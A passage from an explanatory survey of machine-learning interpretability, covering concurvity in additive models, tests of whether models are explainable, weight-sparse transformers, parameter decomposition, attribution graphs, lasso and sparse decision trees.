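Without joint terms, the split into curves is almost unique. One can still add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another, but centring every curve at zero removes that freedom. A more stubborn problem arises if the features depend on one another, as in the case where every flat on record has exactly 25 square metres per room and least squares has no unique solution. These two models, for example, agree on all such flats:

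price = 20 + 3 × size − 10 × rooms

price = 20 + 65 × rooms

But the two models differ on kinds of flat that aren't in the records. For a loft of 100 square metres with a single room, the first model gives 310 thousand and the second gives 85 thousand.

Concurvity is the same problem with curves in place of straight lines. It occurs if some curve of one feature is nearly equal, on the available data, to a sum of curves of other features:

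h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

One can then add any multiple of h₁ to the first feature's curve and subtract the same multiple of each other h from its own feature's curve, and the predictions for these data will hardly change. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that an ordinary check for correlation would miss. The feature x₁ is a random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, x₂ is its absolute value |x₁|, and the outcome is x₂. The two features are uncorrelated, yet the models x₂, |x₁| and 3x₂ − 2|x₁| all predict the outcome perfectly, and the effect of x₂ looks three times as strong in the last model as in the first.

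Siems and colleagues also looked for concurvity in real data, using neural additive models, in which a small neural network computes each curve. They trained such models on Californian house prices, using 60 random starting points. The curves for a district's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other out, so someone who saw only one of them would have greatly overestimated that feature's importance. The importance of strongly correlated features also varied considerably between starting points.

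To fix this, Siems and colleagues penalize the average correlation between pairs of curves during training. With the penalty, households and population both had small effects. The average prediction error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, roughly 10%. They describe this as maintaining high accuracy, though not every user would accept the increase.

A penalty that selects one set of curves doesn't establish that they are the right ones. If two features are identical, the penalised model will rely on one of them, chosen by chance. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, illustrate this with artificial data in which three features, x₁, x₅ and x₆, directly determine the outcome. Because x₅ is the square of another feature, x₃, plus a little noise, a model can use x₃ in its place. The error was 0.528 with the right three features and 0.539 with x₃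 substituted for x₅. Since the error also varied by about 0.01 between training runs, someone who didn't know the formula would have had little reason to reject the second model.

Zhang and colleagues also show that curves can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in a non-linear way, which the penalty doesn't detect. They recommend giving experts several good models to compare instead of one. This is sensible for anyone who wants to learn about the data, but it means more curves to read.

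### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Räz accepts Lipton's point that weights depend on the choice and preparation of features, and calls it a real problem. But he distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and he thinks this problem concerns the latter. People can understand which prices a model will predict even if it represents the housing market poorly.

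This is a good reply to the sign reversal. The models with and without size are different functions, and each weight on rooms correctly describes its own function. The same is true of the two weights on vaccination. Räz's distinction also answers the problem of suppressors, since the weight of −1 describes exactly what the model does with the heartbeat channel, regardless of how that channel relates to the signal. Concurvity makes it uncertain which curves training will produce, but the trained model has definite curves, which anyone can use to find its price for the loft.

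However, the reply supports Räz's reading of a weight better than Lipton's. Räz takes a weight to be how strongly an input counts in calculating the output. Lipton takes it to be the strength of a feature's association with the outcome, which is a claim about the data. That claim can be false, as it is when a suppressor has twice the weight of the informative feature. If decomposability requires weights to be explained in Lipton's way, a linear model with two perfectly clear features can fail the criterion.

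The qualification about the other features depends only partly on facts about the world. As a description of the function, "ten thousand less per extra room at the same size" is always correct. But even the model with a weight of −10 predicts, on average, 65 thousand more for typical four-room flats than for typical three-room flats. Calculating that difference requires data on real flats.

Räz's distinction doesn't help with the two versions of the lift model, because they are the same function. He could answer that it doesn't matter which version people use as long as they grasp the function, which is easy enough with four kinds of flat. For larger models, though, he says that people grasp the function through its written form, by looking at plots of its terms one at a time. They need a convention for dividing the function into terms, and Lengerich and colleagues' convention requires a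 distribution of the data, so the question "What does a lift add?" has no single answer that depends on the model alone.

It is still useful to keep the two kinds of understanding apart. Chen and colleagues showed this by comparing the interventional variant of Shapley values with the variant that takes correlations into account. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by each variant and set them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They then took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The variant that takes correlations into account found more of the 40. An applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs to know about the model, while a biologist is interested in the genes.

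Doctors who check a risk model need both kinds of understanding. The asthma term in the pneumonia model and the age term in the blood pressure example look alike in the formulas, since each lowers the predicted risk for a group that doctors would expect to be in danger. But removing the term makes the pneumonia model safer and the blood pressure model worse. To tell the two cases apart, a doctor has to know that asthmatic patients received intensive care and that normal blood pressure rises with age, neither of which is in the formulas.

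## Do explained parts add up to an explained model?

A doctor could know what every part of a risk model does and still be unable to say what risk it gives a patient. Suppose one part turns the patient's age into a number and another does the same with blood pressure. A doctor who knows only the parts can't tell whether the model adds the two numbers or multiplies them. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) use this example to argue that the way parts combine needs its own explanation. They propose a test of whether a model is inherently explainable, a label researchers usually give to regressions and decision trees by intuition.

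### Claims about parts and claims about combinations

The test represents a model as a graph. The nodes are inputs and calculations, and the connections show which results feed into which calculations. The flat model has three nodes (size, rooms and price) and two connections, with weights 3 and −10.

An explanation attaches claims to pieces of the graph, and each claim needs evidence. The weight is the evidence for the claim "each extra square metre adds 3 thousand". A derivation could support the claim that a piece gives a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. If the piece computes β(age − 50)² plus a constant, with β positive, its slope is 2β(age − 50), which is negative before 50 and positive after. If no derivation is feasible, an experiment can provide evidence, for example by removing the piece and measuring how the predictions change. A patient can understand the claim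 and let a statistician check the evidence.

Further claims describe how the pieces combine, then how those combinations combine, until a single claim covers the model from its inputs to its output. Merry and colleagues say an explanation has full structural coverage when every node falls under a claim about some part, and full compositional coverage when every combination has a claim too. A model is explainable if a valid explanation with both kinds of coverage exists, and explained once someone produces one. For the flat model, two claims about the weights and one about adding the contributions to 20 are enough.

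A model that passes the test is explainable, but one that fails may be explainable too, since somebody could later find a better way to divide it or a different kind of explanation. The claims also only have to be true of the model, not of the world, so the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective could pass despite that mistake.

### From five features to ten thousand

A linear regression with five features passes easily, with one claim for each weight and one saying that the model sums the five contributions. With 10,000 features, each weight still has its own claim, so structural coverage is complete. The claim that the model sums all 10,000 contributions is also true, but it only restates that the model is linear. Merry and colleagues accept this claim as formally valid but expect it to explain nothing to most audiences.

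They suggest grouping the features, for instance into laboratory values, medications and habits, and explaining each group before combining the groups. If the features fell into nested groups of ten, this would take 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 claims about combinations, each involving at most ten things. But features generated by a program may have no meaningful groups, and then the model probably can't be explained this way.

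The parts of a decision tree are its paths. Each path gets a claim of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this", and the claim about how they combine is that exactly one path applies to any case. Merry and colleagues call this simple and comprehensible. But the combination claim is also true of a tree with a million paths, where it is as uninformative as "everything adds up" is for the large regression. If the regression fails for that reason, the large tree should fail too.

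Their example of a failure is a small dense neural network, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. It has 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output:

4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections

Any subset of these connections might be a meaningful part, so there are 2³³⁶ candidates, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. In a sparse network (here, one with few connections), a neuron that connects to only 3 of the 16 neurons in the next layer suggests where a part might begin or end, but the dense network has no such hints.

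The dense network is hard to divide into parts because nobody knows in advance what a meaningful part of it would look like. The number of possible subsets of connections does little to explain this difficulty. A regression with 10,000 features has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such subsets, yet its parts are easy to find, and researchers don't look for parts by trying every subset.

### A full explanation of a heart-risk model

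Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its developers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients. It has 12 predictors, including age, smoking and blood pressure, and three interactions, with separate equations for women and men. The contributions add up to a score η, and the risk is

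risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

where S is the chance that a reference patient gets through the five years without such an event (0.9832 for women). The table applies the formula to a woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol who is in the reference category on everything else.

| | Hazard relative to the first row | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked, no diabetes | 1 | 1.7% |
| Smokes | 1.86 | 3.1% |
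| Has diabetes | 1.72 | 2.9% |
| Smokes and has diabetes | 1.86 × 1.72 = 3.20 | 5.3% |

Smoking alone adds 1.4 percentage points to a healthy woman's risk and diabetes alone adds 1.2, but together they add 3.6. The contributions add up in the score, so they multiply in the hazard (the rate at which events occur). Someone who knew the two separate effects and added them would underestimate the risk of a woman with both factors.

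The explanation has 12 claims about predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about the whole. An AI tool drafted it in about 15 minutes, and Merry and colleagues then spent about two hours refining it before a final check. They report full coverage of both kinds.

Some of the claims conflict with the evidence printed beside them. One says that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the model's figures are 9% for women and 8% for men. Another says that all the demographic coefficients are statistically significant, although family history is not significant in women. A third says that diabetes roughly doubles the hazard at age 40. For women, whose average age in the data is 56.1, the coefficients give

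exp(0.544 + 0.0223 × 16.1) ≈ 2.5

The explanation also combines its formulas incorrectly. In PREDICT, an extra unit of blood pressure matters less for patients who take medication to lower it. The explanation includes this interaction in its formulas for both blood pressure and medication. Each formula is reasonable by itself, but adding them counts the interaction twice, so the sum doesn't match the model. For a treated woman whose systolic pressure is 30 points above average, the interaction contributes −0.0043 × 30 = −0.13 to the score, and counting it twice makes her hazard about 12% too low.

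These mistakes don't count against PREDICT, and they are easy to correct. They are also easy to find, because the format has the advantage of putting the evidence next to each claim. But they show that a declaration of full coverage is worth little until someone independent has checked the claims, including those about combinations.

### How much intuition remains

Merry and colleagues want to replace the standard "we know it when we see it", which a regulator can't audit. Yet they define an explanation as something that its audience can understand and that serves its purpose, and the difficult cases depend mostly on this requirement. It excludes the regression with 10,000 features. It also excludes the dense network, because a true claim for each neuron ("adds up its inputs with these weights and replaces a negative result with zero") and each layer would cover the whole network without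 helping anyone understand it.

They largely accept this, writing that the limit of explainability is whatever an author can demonstrate to the audience's satisfaction. They didn't test an audience, though, and count the paper's readers as the people who verify the PREDICT explanation. Under their test, a regulator no longer has to decide whether a model feels transparent, but can go through a list of claims and reject any that are false or empty.

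Compositional coverage also fills a gap between Lipton's two requirements. A regression with 10,000 well-named features is decomposable but not simulatable. If its features were grouped meaningfully, it could still have full compositional coverage, and people could then understand how it works on a large scale without being able to calculate its predictions.

### Transformers with few connections

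Everybody agrees on what the parts of a regression or a decision tree are, but researchers have to find the parts of a neural network before they can explain them. One approach is to train the network so that its parts are easier to see.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process each token separately. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

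The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that does the task well while everything else stays fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predict code equally well. When the researchers deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on that circuit's task dropped severely.

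The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. The model should therefore make mistakes when closing long nested lists, and Gao and colleagues found that it does.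 Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. People want to understand a whole model so that they can predict its failures on untried inputs, and here understanding one circuit was enough to do that.

Within its own task, the circuit for quotation marks comes close to meeting both of Lipton's requirements, because every connection has a plain meaning and a person could follow the calculation on paper. The model as a whole meets neither requirement. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. The researchers explained three circuits, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. Explaining three tasks, or even all 20, falls far short of structural coverage.

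Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

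### Explaining weights one at a time

Lipton's requirement applies to each parameter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested it almost literally in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They took single non-zero weights from the MLP layers of four models, set each to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

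To check a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. Suppose that removing a weight increases the model's prediction error by 100 units. The rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies removes at least 75 of those units, and restoring it everywhere else instead removes at most 25. A rule fails if it applies to more than half of all positions. The percentages below are for weights whose rule reliably passed on ten new samples of text.

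| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code with Gao and colleagues' method | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a rule that described when they mattered. These figures may be too low, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meanings. But the rules don't describe what a weight does when it matters, so even the weights with rules are not explained in Lipton's sense. Nobody has yet found such a rule for most of the weights in the best of these models.

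### When an isolated part behaves differently

The circuits also raise doubt about whether a part does the same thing alone as it does inside the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then looked for ways the circuits could be misleading.

In one of Drori's tasks, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because the pronoun refers to Leo. The sentences he used to find the circuits always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it can't have relied on the second method.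 Drori repeated the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of these were wrong nearly every time when the genders matched.

He also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some nodes had a clear role that they did not have in the full model.

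Drori blames the search for small circuits, not the sparse training. He set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less faithful ones. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain a network circuit by circuit, because an accurate account of what a circuit does in isolation can misdescribe the model.

### Splitting the weights of an existing model

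Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find a better way to divide a model's weights without changing the model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of several lists, each of which should correspond to one mechanism. A mechanism can then span many neurons, and many mechanisms can share a neuron.

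A small example shows the idea. Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and computes 2a + 4b and 4a − b. It is the sum of two simpler pieces:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Piece 1, based on a + 2b | 2 × (a + 2b) | 1 × (a + 2b) |
| Piece 2, based on a − b | 0 | 3 × (a − b) |
| Sum | 2a + 4b | 4a − b |

Whenever a equals b, the second piece contributes nothing, so removing it wouldn't change the result. There are endless other ways to split the same layer, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input.

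The early version used gradients to estimate which pieces an input needs, but gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a piece. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed removing random combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces instead. The latest version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), also searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

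Two parts of a model that cancel out, one adding 5 to a result and the other subtracting 5, show why combinations need testing. Removing both changes nothing, so a careless tester would conclude that neither is needed. Removing either one alone changes the result, which shows that the model uses both.

This requirement also helps explanations add up. Without it, one could invent a separate piece for every training example that reproduces the model's output on that example and is ignored on all others. Every prediction would then have a perfect one-piece explanation, but the collection would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. The requirement rules this out because unneeded pieces must be harmless in any combination. People can therefore combine the pieces that explain one prediction with those that explain another and still get approximately the right output for both.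 In principle, they could keep merging explanations until they covered the whole model.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, the model needs 205 of these, or about 2%, for each token. Many have a recognisable role. One, for example, is active on words such as "there" and "it" that often come before a form of "to be". Most pieces in the attention layers extend over several attention heads, the units that engineers divide such a layer into, so the obvious parts of the architecture are not the best ones for explaining the model.

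The pieces don't yet add up well enough. With only the pieces that the method marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. The worst combinations of unneeded pieces do much more damage, which Bushnaq and colleagues measure by how far the predictions diverge from the original model's, with zero meaning no difference. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a bad combination and 40 after 320 steps. They argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter. They don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations to add up.

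In Lipton's terms, the method makes progress on parameters by replacing millions of unreadable weights with thousands of pieces that people can often describe. It helps less with calculations, because the pieces interact in the network's non-linear steps, and the researchers have only begun to study how.

### One prompt at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs to trace how pieces work together. An attribution graph shows which parts of the network influenced which others in producing the prediction for a single prompt, and how strongly. Researchers at Anthropic had published a prominent version of the technique in 2025 and applied it to commercial models. They first trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which has many more units than the original but uses only a few at a time. They then calculated the influence of each active unit on later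 units and on the output.

According to Gao and colleagues, the connections between these units are too noisy to read across all prompts at once, so a clean graph has to be limited to one particular prompt. The technique also doesn't fully explain why attention goes to some tokens and not others.

In the model that adds 40 thousand for a top-floor flat in a building with a lift, the lift's influence is 40 thousand for a flat on the top floor and zero for one on the ground floor. A graph for just one of these flats would be correct, but it would not contain the rule that the model multiplies the two features. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise point out that nobody could calculate a model's output from one of their own graphs alone, because the graph records the strength of each influence but not the function that connects the parts.

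The size of a graph also depends heavily on the test used to prune it. In one case, the model had to close an angle bracket after the text "< u , v". With a lenient test, which removes all the unneeded pieces together, 14 pieces were enough. With harmful combinations allowed, these 14 failed completely, and a similar prediction earlier in the same text needed 162. The lenient test also made an important attention layer seem irrelevant. Removing that layer's output pieces reduced the full model's probability for the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015, but under the lenient test the probability stayed at almost 1.

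Because transcoders are substitutes for parts of the original network, they can produce the same outputs through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small logical problem whose true solution is known. Where the original network works in several successive steps, the transcoder can replace them with a sum of single steps, so the intermediate steps are missing from the explanation. One way to avoid this is to analyze the original network directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from learned units, and they trace circuits between those neurons.

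An attribution graph is therefore a local explanation, and Lipton would class it as post-hoc even though it is made of internal parts. It satisfies neither simulatability nor decomposability. In Merry and colleagues' scheme, it could serve as evidence for a claim about a part, but someone would still have to state the claim and check it on other prompts.

### Faithful parts and short descriptions

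In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (May 2026) propose a standard for explanations in parts, whatever method produced them. People should be able to describe each part individually, and the parts, combined according to the model's structure, should give the behaviour of the whole model. Among explanations that are faithful enough, the researchers prefer the shortest.

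Their standard of faithfulness requires the description of each part to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen margin of error. "It computes some mathematical function" is true of every part but too vague to meet this standard. If every reconstruction is exact, assembling them must reproduce the model, so nothing can go missing the way intermediate steps do with transcoders.

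If the explanation of each part has a margin of error, the explained parts may not add up to an explained model. In the additive pneumonia model with its 56 terms, an error of at most 0.01 in each term can change the total score by at most 0.56. In a network, later steps can magnify earlier errors. If each of ten successive steps doubles its input, an error of 0.01 in the result of the first step becomes 0.01 × 2⁹ = 5.12 at the end. So the margin allowed for each part has to depend on how the rest of the model affects that part's error.

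Gauderis and colleagues compare faithful explanations by counting the bits (binary digits) needed to write down the parts and the wiring between them. Their example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each component or wire.

| Version | Components and wires | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
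| One block for everything | 3 × 16 = 48 bits | 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour that share an intermediate step | 10 × 16 = 160 bits | 208 × 8 = 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| Colour no longer uses the shared step | 9 × 16 = 144 bits | 200 × 8 = 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The last version is the shortest, and it also lets a person study colour and animal separately. Splitting a model saves bits as long as the simpler parts save more than the extra wiring adds. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each component or wire matters less than the order of the totals, but the order depends on those numbers. At 100 bits per component or wire, the single block would take 2,348 bits and the last version 2,500.

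They use the same framework to compare existing methods by how closely the parts have to match the original model. A transcoder for a single layer has to imitate that layer, so it can't capture anything that extends over several layers. An attribution graph only has to match the model's overall output, which allows more natural parts but makes it harder to match each part to a component of the original. Weight-sparse transformers avoid this problem because researchers study them directly, but they are new models, so they don't explain any existing one.

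A short description can still be hard to understand. Replacing thirty account details with one compressed score might save many parameters, but explaining the score to a borrower would take longer than explaining the details. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also count the bits needed to interpret the parts, and treat a shorter version as an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation. They admit that the number of bits needed for interpretation depends on the reader, so they choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks structures as people would, compressing the model is certain to improve the explanation. But the mathematics can't establish that a particular code matches people's ranking, and the paper includes no tests with people.

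## What sparsity and simplicity achieve at each level, and what they cost

Gauderis and colleagues measure simplicity in bits, but most researchers count something more visible, such as the features a model uses, and call the model sparse if the count is low. A model that is sparse by one count can still be enormous by another.

### Features, terms, rules and depth

An ordinary linear model has one term for each feature with a non-zero weight. If a formula can also contain powers and products, the number of terms can differ from the number of features. A formula with ten features and every product of up to three of them (such as size × size × rooms) has 285 terms besides the constant.

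For trees and rule lists, people usually count either the rules (the different endings) or the depth (the most questions on any route). A table with a flat price for each of thirty size bands is a tree with one feature and thirty endings. The stroke list has seven endings and a depth of six, while a balanced tree with eight endings has a depth of three.

A low count of parts can also hide complexity within each part. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, replace the usual comparison at each node ("is the flat larger than 70 square metres?") with a curve of one feature, and send a case left or right depending on whether the curve is above zero for that case. On a toy dataset with two features, an ordinary tree needs six splits and a depth of four, while theirs needs two nodes and a depth of two. They prove that the saving in nodes can be arbitrarily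 large. But a reader has to study a curve at each node, and the algorithm builds these curves from small trees, so some of the splits have only moved inside the nodes. The real advantage is that a reader can see everything a node does with a feature in one picture, instead of in several splits scattered over the tree.

### How the lasso removes features

The best-known method for training a linear model with few features is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights:

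½ × average of (actual − prediction)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The analyst chooses λ, and a larger λ removes more features.

The effect is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and standardised, which means rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lasso can then set each weight separately. If least squares alone would give a weight v, the lasso chooses the w that minimises

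½(w − v)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − v + λ, which is zero at w = v − λ. So the lasso subtracts λ from a positive weight and adds it to a negative one. If the weight's magnitude is less than λ, this would carry it past zero, so the minimum is at zero. With λ = 0.5, weights of 3, 0.8 and −0.4 become 2.5, 0.3 and 0.

A penalty on squared weights, ½λw², would instead divide every weight by 1 + λ, giving 2, 0.53 and −0.27. All three features would stay in the model, because the squared penalty is almost zero for a weight close to zero.

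The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps. The weight of 2.5 correctly describes the trained model but is a sixth smaller than the least-squares weight. To avoid this shrinkage, analysts can use the lasso only to choose the features and then train an ordinary linear model on them.

### Searching for the smallest accurate tree

Standard tree algorithms are greedy. They choose the split that gives the largest immediate improvement, then do the same within each branch, and never revise earlier splits. Suppose buyers pay a premium for top-floor flats with a lift and for ground-floor flats without one, where the service charge is lower, and that all four combinations of floor and lift are equally common. Splitting by either floor or lift leaves half the flats on each side with a premium. Neither split has any benefit by the greedy criterion, although three splits together would predict the premium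 perfectly.

Optimal sparse trees avoid this problem by comparing whole trees. The algorithm looks for the tree with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of endings

With λ = 0.01, an extra ending has to correct more than 1% of the predictions to be worth adding. A tree with 7 endings and 28% errors scores 0.35, which is better than the 0.45 scored by a tree with 20 endings and 25% errors.

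There are too many possible trees to try them all. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 810 ways to choose the questions for a full tree of depth 2, about 3.3 million for depth 3 and 19 trillion for depth 4. The algorithm therefore uses bounds to discard whole groups of trees. For instance, once it has found a tree that scores 0.35, it can ignore every tree with more than 35 endings, because the penalty alone would give such a tree a worse score. Newer versions also take their candidate splits from a large boosted model. This saves much more time, but the result is then at best optimal among trees that use those splits.

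### What a sparse model offers at each level

Sparsity helps most with understanding the whole model. If the lasso cuts a model from 1,000 features to ten, working out a prediction by hand takes under two minutes instead of nearly three hours. As with the stroke list, people can ignore the features that a small model doesn't use. Räz notes that this holds for sparse linear models as well as for small trees.

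Sparsity does much less for decomposability. If a sparse model keeps only V7 and V12 of a bank's 500 anonymous features, there are fewer parts to explain, but those two are no easier to explain. The lasso penalty can even favour obscure features. Suppose thirty uncorrelated account details matter equally, and the data also contain a compressed score that combines them. A weight of 1 on the score gives the same prediction as a weight of 1/√30 on each of the thirty standardised details. Those thirty weights add up to √30, so the lasso penalises the details a borrower would recognise about 5.5 times as much as the score. *The Standard Interpretable Model* similarly objects that the inputs of linear models and decision trees are only assumed to match concepts people already have.

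A sparse linear model explains each prediction with a short list of contributions, because features with zero weight contribute nothing. Upadhya and Cohen add that deeper trees produce longer explanations. Merging overlapping conditions removes some of that length. For example, "above 40 square metres, above 55, no lift, at most 90" reduces to "between 55 and 90 square metres, no lift". A short explanation from a sparse model is also complete, whereas LIME's lists are short because LIME leaves out the less important words.

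A prediction can also depend on few past cases instead of few features. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modify large networks that use the examples in a new table of data to make predictions for it. They make each prediction a weighted average of the training examples' outcomes. To measure how concentrated the weights are, they use perplexity, which works like an effective number of examples. A hundred equal weights have a perplexity of 100, while weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ have a perplexity of 2.8. On 55 datasets, the modified networks performed about as well as existing ones. An estate agent could see which earlier sales determined a valuation, but not why the network treated those flats as similar, because only its last step is transparent.

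### Choosing between near-duplicates

Suppose the records contain two measurements of each flat's size, one from the agent and one from the land registry, which differ only by small errors. A model can put a weight of 3 on either, or 1.5 on both, and make almost the same predictions. The lasso's penalty is also the same, since |3| + |0| = |1.5| + |1.5|. Tiny differences in the training data therefore determine which column gets most or all of the weight, and next year's records could reverse the choice. A squared penalty would be 9 for the single weight and 4.5 for the two equal ones, so the model would reliably split the weight between the columns, but it would no longer be sparse.

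In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting a sparse set of weights before checking that it is stable. If the selected features change when the data change slightly, the weights should not be read as findings. Analysts can test this by retraining the model on many random subsets of the records and counting how often each feature is selected. Murdoch and colleagues recommend sparsity when the analyst believes only a few signals matter, as in genomics, where a dataset may have millions of features and biologists need a manageable list for further experiments.

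Because the lasso's choice between the two measurements is unstable, people are wrong to infer from it that the dropped one doesn't matter. The choice can also make valuations less accurate. If the registry is out of date for flats that owners have extended, a model that happened to keep the registry's column will undervalue those flats, an error it would have avoided with the agent's column.

### Simplicity on two scales

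Räz uses a method called MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) to show that the different counts don't combine into one measure of simplicity. MARS builds its formula from hinges, which are functions that stay at zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line, or the mirror image of this. For example:

price = 60 + 4 × max(0, size − 20) − 2 × max(0, size − 70)

Here each additional square metre adds 4 thousand between 20 and 70 square metres and 2 thousand above 70. MARS can also multiply hinges of different features to represent interactions. It adds hinges as long as they improve the fit, up to a preset number of terms, and then removes terms to balance accuracy against simplicity.

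Each added feature or bend makes a model less simple in this calculation, so MARS needs a weight for bends relative to features. Suppose one model uses only size and has four bends, while another uses four features and has one bend. If each bend counts as much as c features, their complexities are 1 + 4c and 4 + c. The first model is simpler if c is below 1 and more complex if c is above 1. Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular value of c. Analysts can choose the value that gives the most accurate predictions, but that value need not match how hard people find a bend compared with a feature.

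The only functions that are both linear models and decision trees are constants, which Räz calls maximally interpretable. In the flat example, such a model would predict the average of 200 thousand for every flat. It would be as simple as a model can be by any measure, but it could not distinguish cheap flats from expensive ones.

### Why a simple model is often accurate enough

Murdoch and colleagues warn that restricting a model's form can reduce its accuracy. In many practical problems, however, the loss is negligible. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model on FICO loan data with 23 features. Accuracy ranged only from 69.7% for random forests to 73.8% for a two-layer additive model, and an eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. A single optimal sparse tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate and took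 8.1 seconds to find. An additive model with 11 features and no interactions reached 72.3%. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers of the competition that released these data had thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on them.

The explanation that Rudin's group proposes starts from the number of good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance after the film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crime differently. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some class that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

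error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

With θ = 0.01, these are all the models within one percentage point of the best.

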